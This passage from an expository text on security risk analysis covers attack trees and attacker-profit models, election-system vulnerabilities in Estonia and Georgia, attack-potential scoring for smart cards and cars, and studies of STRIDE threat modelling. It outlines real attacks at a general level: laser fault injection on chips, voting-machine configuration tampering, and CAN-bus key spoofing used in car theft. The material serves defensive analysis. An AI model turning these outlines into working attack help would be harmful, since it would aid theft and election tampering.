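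The task force also pointed out that most of the attacks could happen by accident, and adversary profiles don't help with accidents. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) describe the 2006 congressional race in Sarasota County, Florida, where 17,846 ballots on electronic machines showed no vote for either candidate. That was 14.9 percent of the votes cast, in a race decided by 369 votes. Either the machines failed or voters overlooked the contest on a confusing screen, and neither explanation involves a conspirator. An official may rule out software tampering because it takes too many conspirators, but a mistake could still produce the same wrong total. Audits catch both, so they are worth more than a count of conspirators alone would suggest.

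### Attacks that do not pay

Schneier ruled out attacks on the safe that cost more than its contents were worth, but he didn't account for the chance that the attacker would fail or be arrested. Buldas, Laud and colleagues included both risks in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*. They assumed that an attacker attacks only if he expects to profit, and that he then chooses the most profitable attack.

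The simplest form of the calculation is:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost − expected penalty

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.3, brings a gain of 100 if it succeeds, costs 20 and carries an expected penalty of 15. The expected profit is 30 − 20 − 15 = −5, so the defender rules the attack out, even if the attacker has far more than 20 to spend. If an ideological attacker values the same result at 200, the expected profit is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and the attack stays on the list even though the system hasn't changed. The attack breaks even when success is worth about 117 to the attacker. That figure may be more useful to the defender than a decision to keep or drop the attack, because the defender can then ask who would value the result more highly than that.

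The expected penalty needs some care, since an attacker may face different risks if he succeeds and if he fails. Buldas and colleagues wrote π for the average penalty after a success and π⁻ for the average penalty after a failure. Each is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. With p for the chance of success, the formula becomes:

expected profit = −cost + p × (gain − π) − (1 − p) × π⁻

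In their example, the gain is $150,000, the chance of success is 10 percent and the cost is $14,000. A successful attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting caught and paying $200,000, so the expected penalty π is $2,000. An unsuccessful attacker has a 10 percent chance of paying $10,000, so the expected penalty π⁻ is $1,000. The expected profit is −$14,000 + $14,800 − $900 = −$100, so a rational attacker would not attack.

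The attacker decides against the break-in by a very thin margin. If the chance of success were 10.1 percent instead of 10, his expected profit would be $49. No expert can estimate a break-in's chance of success to a tenth of a percentage point, so a result this close to zero should not rule out an attack.

To apply the formula to a tree, Buldas and colleagues carried the cost, the chance of success and the two penalties up from the leaves. At an OR node, the attacker takes the child with the highest expected profit. At an AND node, the analyst adds the costs, multiplies the chances of success, and works out the average penalties from the ways the steps can succeed or fail. The gain stays the same at every node because a partly completed attack has no obvious value. They tried the method on a software company, using altered figures. A competitor might steal the company's unfinished code by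 bribing a programmer, hacking the network or hiring a robber, and would then still have to turn the code into a product.

### Correcting the profit calculation

The rule for OR nodes can discard the wrong attack. Suppose a thief would gain 100 and faces no penalties. He can get into a building by one route that costs 10 and works half the time, or by another that costs 29 and works 70 percent of the time. Judged separately, the first route has an expected profit of 40 and the second 41, so the calculation keeps the second. But the thief must also open a cabinet, which costs 10 and works half the time. With the second route, the whole attack succeeds 35 percent of the time and costs 39, for an expected profit of −4. With the first, it succeeds 25 percent of the time and costs 20, for an expected profit of 5. Because the calculation has already discarded the first route, the analyst wrongly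 concludes that the building is safe.

The same rule allows the attacker only one alternative at each OR node. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-parameter Attack Trees*, let him try several at once and looked for the most profitable combination of leaves. They proved that this always gives him at least as much expected profit as the original rules, so the original calculation could only underestimate his profit, which is the dangerous error for the defender. The exact calculation satisfies Mauw and Oostdijk's requirement that the result depend on the attacks and not on how the analyst drew the tree, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of leaves.

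A real attacker can also wait to see whether the first attempt works. Suppose he spends 45 on preparation and can then try one or both of two break-ins, each costing 10 and succeeding half the time, independently of the other. The gain is 100 and there are no penalties.

| What the attacker does | Expected cost | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one break-in | 55 | 50% | −5 |
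| Tries both at once | 65 | 75% | 10 |
| Tries the second only if the first fails | 60 | 75% | 15 |

An analyst who considered only the first row would rule this attacker out. In *Upper Bounds for Adversaries' Utility in Attack Trees*, Buldas and Stepanenko (2012) criticized all the earlier work in this line, including Buldas's own, because it could calculate a negative profit when a profitable attack existed. They let the attacker try steps in any order and choose each one after seeing the result of the last. Calculating the attacker's exact best profit would be too laborious, so they calculated an upper bound, which is safer for pruning than an underestimate. If the bound is below zero, the defender can safely rule out the attack, provided the tree contains every reasonable step. If it is above zero, a profitable attack may or may not exist.

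### Two internet voting systems, two verdicts

Estonia first let voters nationwide cast binding ballots over the internet in 2005. Voters identify themselves with a state-issued electronic identity card and can replace an online vote by voting again. The US Department of Defense had developed an internet voting system called SERVE for soldiers and other Americans abroad. It cancelled the project in 2004, after four computer scientists who had reviewed the design warned that attackers could tamper with votes on a large scale. Two of them, David Jefferson and David Wagner, later joined the Brennan Center task force.

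The two systems were technically quite similar, so the opposite decisions needed explaining. Buldas and Mägi (2007), in *Practical Security Analysis of E-Voting Systems*, applied the profit calculation to both. They considered only attacks large enough to affect an election's result, and estimated what such attacks would cost and how likely the attackers were to succeed or get caught. In their model, the Estonian system was secure and SERVE was not, because small technical differences made large-scale fraud profitable only in SERVE.

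Buldas and Mägi admitted that they knew little about many of the values they had entered, but their main results held when they varied those values. This supports the ranking of the two systems more than it supports the word "secure", which here means that no attacker of the kind they assumed would find large-scale fraud worthwhile. Varying the costs and probabilities does not test whether they assumed the right kind of attacker.

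Buldas and colleagues had already seen the difficulty in earlier work. They argued that most motives can be given a price, even the wish to spread fear or win admiration among hackers, but conceded in a footnote that some attacks, above all terrorism, fit the model badly. They thought this hardly mattered because a 2004 report linked only 1 percent of threats to information systems to terrorist motives. That is a fair defense for a software company worried about a competitor, but a national election attracts a different mix of enemies, and one attack by a hostile government could matter more than all the unprofitable frauds the model excludes.

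For *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues observed Estonia's 2013 municipal elections, read the published code and attacked a copy of the system in a laboratory. They assumed from the start that they were dealing with dishonest insiders and attackers backed by a foreign state. Malicious software on a voter's computer could capture the identity card's codes and later use them to cast a replacement vote. Malicious software on the vote-counting server could change the result. The researchers also reported careless procedures, such as officials typing passwords in view of a camera, which made some steps cheaper than the design implied.

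These findings do not refute Buldas and Mägi's arithmetic, because a laboratory attack shows that a step is possible but gives little evidence of how likely an attacker is to carry it out undetected in a real election. But a government that wants to choose its neighbor's leaders can value success at almost any sum, and it need not fear the courts of the country it attacks. With a very large gain and a penalty near zero, even an expensive attack with a modest chance of success becomes worthwhile. Against such an opponent, a defender has to show that the attack will fail or that an audit will expose it in time to correct the result.

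### Georgia's voting machines

Later tests of American voting machines support the task force's concern about software. The *DEF CON 27 Voting Village Report* (2019), based on work at an annual hackers' conference, found that voting hardware on sale in the United States was still vulnerable. Halderman (2023), who had also worked on the Estonian study, described a closer examination of the touchscreen machines that Georgia uses statewide. He and Drew Springall carried it out for plaintiffs suing the state. Voters choose on the screen, the machine prints a ballot, and a separate scanner counts it.

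The most serious flaw was in how the machines load the list of contests and candidates before an election. Workers prepare the list as a file on a central computer in the county office and carry it to each machine on a USB stick. An intruder who alters the file in the right way can install his own program on every machine in the county without visiting a polling place.

The examination took about 12 person-weeks. This is a rare measured value for a leaf that the task force could only mark as requiring knowledge, though the researchers had advantages an outsider might lack, including a machine to test. But in early 2021, insiders in at least one Georgia county gave outsiders repeated access to voting equipment over several weeks, and copies of the software spread widely, so people with no contact with election officials could study it.

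The episode also shows how an attack can need worryingly few informed participants. An official who lets a visitor in because he believes he is helping to investigate fraud does not know that the visitor may be preparing to commit it. By the task force's definition, he is not an informed participant, so the attacker gains an insider's access without raising the count. The Brennan Center's *Securing the 2024 Election* (2023) now lists insider attacks from within election offices among the main threats to US elections.

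Paper gives less protection here than the task force's remedy might suggest. The scanner reads a square barcode that voters cannot read, and ignores the printed names. If malicious software changes only the barcode, a rigorous audit of the names can find the fraud. If it changes both, the records all match and only the voter can notice the change. In a mock election, Halderman and his students secretly programmed the machines to change one vote on every printout, and only about 6 percent of the voters reported it. In the November 2020 election, University of Georgia researchers observed voters whom poll workers had prompted to check their ballots, and just over half barely glanced at them.

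At a 6 percent reporting rate, 51,891 altered ballots in Pennasota would produce about 3,100 complaints. With 1,000 voters at each polling place, that is fewer than one complaint per polling place. Halderman estimated a similarly low number for a race with a margin of half a percent, and pointed out that officials could neither tell which complaints were true nor recover the voters' real choices. The attack defeats the audit without adding anyone to the conspiracy. Having voters mark their ballots by hand prevents this attack, because no computer records their choices on the paper.

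Dominion, the manufacturer, hired the research organization MITRE to respond. According to Halderman, MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible" because it assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. In attack-tree terms, MITRE pruned the attacks by assuming the adversary lacked access. By the time the dispute became public, outsiders had already gained access to the equipment in Georgia, and related breaches had occurred in Michigan and Colorado. The US agency responsible for election infrastructure had confirmed the flaws and advised officials to address them as soon as possible. Halderman is a party to this argument, and he knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes. Even so, an analyst cannot keep assuming that access is strictly controlled after outsiders have gained it.

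### An attacker who wanted something else

The Russian interference of 2016 tested the adversary profile rather than the voting machines. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Bridging Divides* (2025) calls it the first known large-scale attempt by a foreign adversary to target the machinery of US elections. Russian intelligence gained access to parts of several state or local electoral boards, and Norden and Vandewalker cited press reports that hackers had hit systems in 39 states. In Illinois, investigators found signs that intruders had tried to delete or alter voter records.

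The systems that the US government identified as targets did not count votes, and by 2017 there was no evidence that the intruders had changed the count. This is consistent with analyses that judged large-scale vote switching difficult or unprofitable, but such analyses can miss attackers with other aims. US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia wanted to undermine public faith in the democratic process and harm Hillary Clinton's candidacy. An attacker with those aims does not need 51,891 votes in Pennasota and can instead make voters doubt the result by breaking into a registration database. That attack would not appear in a tree whose goal is to switch votes.

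Counting conspirators is a poor way to measure such an attacker. An intelligence service may assign hundreds of informed participants to an operation, but they are employees who are paid to keep secrets and have little to fear from American police. The task force's assumption that a large team will leak fits a conspiracy of party workers much better. Exposure may not even count as failure, since news of a break-in can itself weaken confidence in the election.

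The profit formula has the same gap, because it includes a gain only when the attacker succeeds. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a 30 percent chance of success, the expected profit was −5. If a failed attempt that becomes public is worth 20 to the attacker, that adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 and raises the expected profit to 9. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats quoted a passage saying that US intelligence agencies expected Russia to apply what it had learned to later campaigns, including against American allies. Estonia, a NATO member on Russia's border, has reason to include the payoff from publicized failures in its calculations.

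Audits also help against an attacker who wants people to doubt the count, though neither measure captures this benefit. Norden and Vandewalker urged states to replace paperless machines and check the paper records after every election. If officials can show from the paper that the count was right, a break-in that doesn't change the ballots is worth less to this attacker.

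## Smart cards and cars: scoring how hard an attack is

Researchers spent 12 person-weeks on Georgia's voting machines, which gave analysts a measured value for one leaf. Laboratories that test smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, routinely produce such values. They attack each new chip for months and convert the effort into a points score called attack potential. The car industry later adopted the score for its attack trees, where the values have been based more on judgment and less on testing.

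### Five kinds of effort

The score comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories test security products and official bodies certify them. A developer claims that a product resists attackers at the Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High level. The laboratory looks for attacks that work and scores the effort each one takes. The points below come from the Common Criteria evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

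| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; from two to six months, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 in turn; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

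The developer shares restricted knowledge with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies he uses up. If he can't get enough time or copies, the evaluator rules the attack out regardless of its other scores.

The evaluator adds up the five values. The successful attack with the lowest total determines which attackers the product resists. Smart cards have their own points table and thresholds.

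| Strongest attacker the product resists | Lowest total, general method | Lowest total, smart cards |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four levels | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

The manual's worked example is a login that uses a pass number of four to six digits, with no digit repeated. A user who picks only four digits has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system forbids the 14 whose digits are consecutive in ascending or descending order, which leaves 5,026. It also limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so he needs about 42 hours on average. A layman with ordinary equipment can do this within a week, and the manual gives the attack 1 point.

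That total assumes unlimited access to the terminal. The manual's text calls the access "easy", which would add 1 point. But easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours at the keyboard could count as moderate, which would add 4. All of these totals are in the bottom band, so the choice of access rating doesn't matter here, but near a threshold it could decide whether a product passes.

The table has no row for motivation because, according to the manual, nobody can derive the probability of an attack from how much the attacker wants to succeed, except at the extremes. The developer considers motivation earlier, when choosing which level of attacker to resist. The evaluator therefore does not need the estimates of gain and punishment that the Estonian voting analysis depended on.

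### Inventing an attack and repeating it

The first person to extract a key from a card may need months, but someone repeating the attack may need only the first person's notes. The general method gives the whole effort a single score. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) scores the two stages, called identification and exploitation, separately because organizations that rely on certified cards need to know how hard an attack will be "once a script is published on the Internet". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adopted this approach in its own *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which Europe's certification group endorsed in March 2025.

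| Factor | Levels | Inventing | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour, a day, a week, a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, experts in several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Cards needed | Under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
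| Equipment | None, standard, specialized, bespoke, several bespoke kinds | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

In one attack that ENISA describes, the attacker opens the card's package and fires a laser at the chip while it is encrypting, so that the chip makes an error. He can then work out the key by comparing faulty results with correct ones. Most of the work is finding the right spot to hit and the right moment to hit it. ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for rated examples, so the ratings here are illustrative.

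| Factor | Inventing the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 5 | Most of a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Supplied by the script | 0 |
| Cards needed | About 20 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser workstation | 3 | Laser workstation | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 9 |

The evaluator adds the two totals to get 25 points, so this card resists Moderate attackers but not High ones. For a criminal who obtains the script, however, the attack scores only the 9 points in the right-hand column. ENISA assumes that inventors share everything with later attackers, but concedes that this is a worst case because rival gangs may keep their methods to themselves.

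The score depends heavily on whether all the cards share a key. If they contain the same master key, the script can include it, and ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack. The total drops from 25 to 16, so the card resists only Basic attackers. Giving each card its own key doesn't make the laser work more difficult, but a thief has to repeat it for every card.

A key can also stop working before the attacker extracts it. If a bank blocks a lost card within days, an attack that takes a week to extract that card's individual key is useless, but a key that works throughout the system may still be worth a year's effort.

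A card's score can fall even if the card doesn't change. When someone develops a new type of attack, ENISA counts the development time and expertise only until a date set by the certification bodies. Suppose that date has passed for the laser attack, and a proficient person can now adapt it to this card in less than a week. The points for inventing it fall from 16 to 10 and the total from 25 to 19, so the card resists only Basic attackers.

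### Where the points come from

These values are better grounded than most leaf values because the laboratories carry out attacks on real cards. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months. Evaluators then justify their scores in a report, which the developer can challenge. If the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

Laboratories get help that a thief would lack. A developer may supply the evaluator with open samples, on which he can run his own test programs or switch off some protections, or with cards whose keys he knows. Such samples save months of searching. To correct for them, the evaluator scores the attack twice. The first score is based on the estimated effort without the samples. The second is based on what he actually did, plus up to 9 points for the difficulty of obtaining the samples, since an attacker might get them by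 theft or bribery. The lower score normally counts, and if the two differ widely, someone has to find out why.

ENISA also ties equipment points to prices. Tools costing up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialized, and more expensive ones are bespoke. High-end graphics cards already count as standard. ENISA plans to update the list as computing power grows and tools become cheaper or easier to get. Common Criteria (2013) records earlier changes to the smart-card rating categories, made in March 2009. According to slides by CESTI LETI, a testing laboratory, smart cards needed their own table because the state of the art was moving extremely quickly and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

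The testing has limits. Evaluators often estimate the effort needed to repeat an attack instead of repeating it, and they need not look for attacks beyond the level the developer claimed to resist. New flaws can also appear while the paperwork is being completed. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one is 30 or more days old when the final report is ready.

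The weights are an agreement among specialists about how to compare different kinds of effort. Testing can show that an attack took an expert two months, but not that two months should be worth 5 points. The general manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for other products.

### Why points do not add up like money

On a tree with dollar costs, the analyst adds the costs of an AND node's children. Attack-potential scores can't be added this way, because the attacker does not have to acquire the same expertise or equipment twice. Suppose two necessary steps each take a week (1 point), an expert (6) and the same specialized workbench (4). One expert with one workbench can do both steps in two weeks, which scores 2 + 6 + 4 = 12, so the product resists only Basic attackers. Adding the steps' separate scores of 11 would give 22, and the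 product would wrongly be rated as resisting Moderate attackers.

ENISA avoids this mistake by scoring the complete attack once, however many steps it has. An analyst can do the same in a tree by carrying the five factors upward separately and converting them to points only at the top. At an AND node, the analyst adds the days, normally takes the highest level of expertise, knowledge and equipment, and works out the total access needed.

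As with the guard's bribe, he also can't just pick the lowest-scoring child at each OR node. Suppose the first step takes either an expert (6 points) or specialized equipment (4), and the second takes an expert (6). Choosing the equipment for the first step brings the whole attack to 10 points, while using the same expert for both steps keeps it at 6.

A single total also doesn't account for who the attacker is. An attack that needs a week (1), a proficient person (3), critical knowledge (11) and specialized equipment (4) looks fairly hard at 19 points, but an employee who already has the knowledge needs only the other 8. The Common Criteria manual therefore lets developers describe their assumed attackers factor by factor, for instance as experts with specialized equipment. This description is more useful for pruning than a single level because an analyst can compare it directly with each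 attack.

### The scale moves into cars

*Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) combined attack potential with attack trees for connected cars. It came from EVITA, an EU-funded project whose partners included BMW and Bosch. The trees covered attacker goals such as braking someone else's car, turning traffic lights green and reducing a toll bill.

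Ruddle and colleagues scored the lowest-level attacks with nearly the same points as the current general manual, then converted each total to an "attack probability" from 5 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The name is misleading because the number reflects how many people could succeed. They assumed that someone would attempt any attack that promised even a small benefit.

An OR node takes the highest value among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest. Suppose an attacker can make a car brake by getting into the car (5) and rewriting the brake controller (2), or by breaking into the entertainment unit (4) and sending false messages from there (3). With these invented values, the first route rates 2 and the second rates 3, so the goal rates 3.

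This method discards information. Two easy steps still rate as easy together even if one needs an expert and the other a company secret, although needing both makes the attack harder. The error is on the safe side as long as the leaf scores are right and no step makes another easier, because the complete attack is then at least as hard as its hardest step. Shared steps don't distort the rating, just as they didn't for skill.

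Ruddle and colleagues rated each attack's risk by combining its difficulty with the severity of the harm and, where safety was at stake, the driver's ability to prevent an accident, so difficulty alone did not rule an attack out. A very hard attack that causes a trivial financial loss gets the lowest risk level, R0. An equally hard attack that could kill people in several vehicles gets R5 if the drivers can do nothing about it, and the easiest attack with that effect gets R7+, a level the team thought unlikely to be acceptable. They then proposed "cutting branches" from the tree with countermeasures, starting where the risk was highest.

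The current industry standard, ISO/SAE 21434, appeared in 2021. It rates attack feasibility as high, medium, low or very low, where high means the attack is easy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), analysts can find the attacks by working down a tree from each threat or up from known weaknesses. Manufacturers have a strong reason to use the standard because, in countries that apply UN Regulation 155, they must show that they manage cybersecurity risks before they can sell a new type of vehicle. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) reports that customers now request this evidence throughout the supply chain.

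The standard kept the familiar points for everything except time:

| Elapsed time | Common Criteria, general method | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 0 |
| One month | 4 | 1 |
| Six months | 17 | 4 |
| Three years | 19 | 10 |

Suppose an attack takes an expert with specialized equipment six months and needs only public information and unlimited access. By the Common Criteria table, it scores 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, so even a product that resists High attackers may be vulnerable to it. By the car standard, it scores 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, or medium feasibility. The lower points for time suit a product that stays on the road for many years. But an analyst who copies a total from one scheme to the other could easily rule out an attack that someone could readily carry out.

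### Would two analysts give the same score?

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't require analysts to use attack potential. They may instead use part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for rating software flaws, or rate an attack only by how close the attacker must get. Röttgermann and colleagues, consultants who assess companies against the standard, say the three methods would be unlikely to produce the same ratings.

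They tested a fourth, HEAVENS, which many of their clients used. It scores the same factors except time, each from 0 to 3. To compare it with attack potential, they set the points for time at half the sum of the other four factors and went through all 256 combinations. The two methods agreed in 189. HEAVENS rated the attack one level more feasible in 55 cases and one level less feasible in 12. In those 12 cases, the lower rating could lead a company to skip a countermeasure it needs.

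This agreement, which the consultants found very convincing, is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated time from the other factors. They therefore never tested an attack that needs years but little skill, or one that a well-equipped expert finishes in an afternoon, which are the cases where leaving out time would matter most.

The comparison also didn't involve any raters. Röttgermann and colleagues expected experts to disagree about the values they enter, and noted that a counting system can't remove that uncertainty, but they didn't measure it. A smart-card laboratory can do more testing if its rating is challenged, but a car analyst rating an early design has nothing to attack yet, so a rating of "expert, six months" may be only an opinion. Experiments on how reliably people make such estimates therefore matter more for cars than for cards.

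### A Jeep on the highway and a speaker that steals cars

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They broke into the entertainment unit through its cellular connection, rewrote the software of a chip linking it to the car's internal network, and sent false commands. They could cut the transmission on a highway and disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

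Readers of the EVITA trees could have anticipated this route. Six years earlier, Ruddle and colleagues had drawn a tree of attacks on the entertainment unit that included going through the part of the car that handles internet connections. They had also listed gaining a reputation as a hacker as a possible motive.

The Jeep attack took about a year of research. A rough score under ISO/SAE 21434 would be 10 for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for equipment, and 0 for knowledge and access because the researchers could study their own car. The total of 20 means low feasibility. Under the general Common Criteria table the total would be 29, above the threshold for resisting High attackers. Once the program existed, a proficient person could have used it on other vulnerable Jeeps within a week, which would score 3 points. No criminals are known to have exploited the flaw before the recall fixed it.

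Inventions for stealing cars have since reached the market. In 2022 thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 in London from Ian Tabor, an automotive security researcher. He and the engineer Ken Tindell investigated, and Tindell published the explanation in 2023. The thieves had pulled away part of the bumper, unplugged a headlight and connected a device to the wiring behind it. The device sent false messages on the car's internal network indicating that a valid key was present. Tabor bought one of these devices, which was hidden in the case of a portable loudspeaker. The added electronics cost about $10, and sellers asked as much as €5,000 for such devices.

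Suppose an expert (6) took up to six months (4) to develop the device, with restricted information (3), easy access to a car (1) and specialized equipment (4). The total is 18, which is medium feasibility. The buyer needs no expertise or secret information, so he scores 1 for access and at most 4 for equipment, if the device counts as specialized. His total of at most 5 is high feasibility. If he uses a €5,000 device on 50 cars, it costs him €100 per theft.

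Selling the device replaces a whole branch of the attack tree with a single leaf. The inventor had to learn the network's messages, work out how to imitate the key and build the hardware, but the thief only has to buy the device and reach the wiring. An analyst who had pruned the branch because ordinary thieves lack the expertise would have wrongly ruled out the theft, even though the thieves do lack it.

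The Common Criteria manual includes this exception, stating that less expert attackers can usually do less with equipment unless other people create and distribute tools that take little skill to use. Ruddle and colleagues also noted that repeating an attack takes less effort than developing it, but they scored both stages together. A combined score makes sense for estimating whether anyone will develop an attack. To decide whether ordinary thieves can carry it out, the defender needs the score for repetition alone, and should assume that someone will sell the tool if enough people would pay for it. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), which covers login software, also separates the two stages. A car analyst could do the same by recording both scores on every leaf.

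### Machine learning and the expertise scale

ENISA's 2025 document covers machine learning as a laboratory technique. An attacker records a chip's power consumption or radiation while it handles keys he knows, trains a model on the recordings, and uses it to recover an unknown key from another card. He needs a suitable card for training, which may be a similar product with weaker protections. The evaluator scores the difficulty of getting that card the same way as the difficulty of getting an open sample.

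ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables when computing power increases, tools become cheaper or more available, or new tools appear. An AI assistant that wrote the analysis programs and explained the manuals to a novice would also reduce the time and expertise an attack takes. ENISA defines a proficient attacker partly as someone with enough practice and knowledge to operate ready-made tools from their manuals. A layman with a good enough assistant might qualify, and evaluators would have to decide whether to score him as proficient. In the laser example, changing the rating of the person who repeats the attack from proficient to layman lowers the total from 25 to 23 and the card's resistance from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

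## STRIDE and attack trees under test: what analysts miss and misjudge

A car analyst's estimate that an attack would take an expert six months may be only an opinion, and the analyst's list of attacks may be incomplete. Researchers have tested both the lists and the estimates, and their results on the lists are more informative.

### Two thirds of the threats missed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. The students worked in 14 teams over three successive years. Each team drew a diagram of the system's programs, data stores and users and the data moving between them. It then looked up which STRIDE categories apply to each kind of part, and went through a published catalog of 12 threat trees to decide which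 leaves applied. The students thus had a library of ready-made trees, much as Schneier had hoped analysts would. They also had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training.

Two of the researchers independently graded the reports of the ten teams from the first two years and disagreed about fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats.

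| | Average of ten teams | Most complete team | Least complete team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |

On average, 81 percent of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36 percent of the threats that applied. It found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up.

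In the third year the system also had login and access controls. The four teams drew diagrams more than three times as large and spent almost three times as long, but found only 31 percent of the threats. A single researcher graded these reports.

The students found the method fairly easy and did not realize how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer did not correctly identify more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did. In the two categories with the most missed threats, information disclosure and denial of service, the researchers saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. The researchers thought the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. The catalog has 20 leaves for denial of service alone.

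The researchers counted a threat as missed if a leaf in the catalog applied and the team gave no example of it. Attacks outside the catalog couldn't count as missed, so the true share of missed threats may be higher. The count also gives minor and severe threats equal weight. Experienced professionals might do better than students.

For pruning, a missed threat is usually worse than an incorrect one. A missed threat is typically another way in, which belongs under an OR node, so leaving it out can only make the system look harder to attack. An analyst who forgot about bribery when drawing the attack tree for the safe would put the cheapest attack without special equipment at $60,000 instead of $20,000, and would wrongly rule out every unequipped burglar with a budget between those amounts. An incorrect threat doesn't hide an attack, though it may lead the defender to buy an unnecessary countermeasure.

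These figures support Schneier's advice to pass the tree to someone else. If each team independently finds 36 percent of the threats, two teams together find 59 percent and four find 83 percent. Real teams with the same training will overlap more, but since they did not all miss the same threats, a second team's list should still add a good deal.

Some evidence also suggested that STRIDE helps. The third-year teams wrote security requirements for logins and access before the analysis and again afterwards. Before it, every team assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, the teams considered fake sites that might deceive customers, and called for hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire. No comparison group spent the same time on the system without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from getting to know the system better.

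### Later experiments with STRIDE

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, compared examining each component of a design by itself with examining pairs of components that interact. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports that examining components by themselves gave better results.

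*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a second test, on a home monitoring system, that did not confirm that advantage. This time the teams that examined interactions did better, but Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, report that the difference was not significant in either productivity or precision. The replication did not count missed threats, so it does not show which variant produces the more complete list, and completeness matters most for pruning.

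Novices' lists also tend to have gaps in the same categories. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, note that experts cover the six categories fairly evenly, while non-experts report many threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The 57 students did the same, partly because STRIDE applies those three categories to more kinds of parts and the catalog lists more threats under them. Spoofing and elevation of privilege get less attention, although stealing a login or gaining an administrator's powers is often a step toward a further attack. Anyone who builds a tree from a novice's list should check those two categories again.

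Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment to test whether advice from a language model helps people judge threats. Each participant reads descriptions of threats to two common software tasks, updating a shared code repository and deploying a program on a cluster of computers. Half the threats are real and half are bogus. In one bogus threat, an outsider without privileges submits code to the repository, which the repository's protection rules would prevent. Participants also get a diagram of the system, access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, both, or neither.

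Mbaka and Tuma expected people who trusted the model's first answer to accept more bogus threats. They ran a pilot with 41 master's students and planned the main experiment with practitioners. Its results will apply to a model that is now several generations old. Participants also judge threats that someone else has listed, which the students in the earlier study already did fairly well. Those students needed more help finding threats.

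### Reading a tree and deciding with it

Attack trees may help people find more threats than some other methods. In an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre, 63 students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how someone could abuse each function of a system. The students rated the two techniques about equally. Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison with people from industry, who also found more threats with attack trees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

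A defender also has to explain the tree to managers, who may not be engineers. In a study by Lallie and colleagues, participants with a computing background understood fault trees much better than those without one. In tests by Broccia and colleagues, 25 people and later 49 computer engineering students understood attack-defense trees well, but all had technical training.

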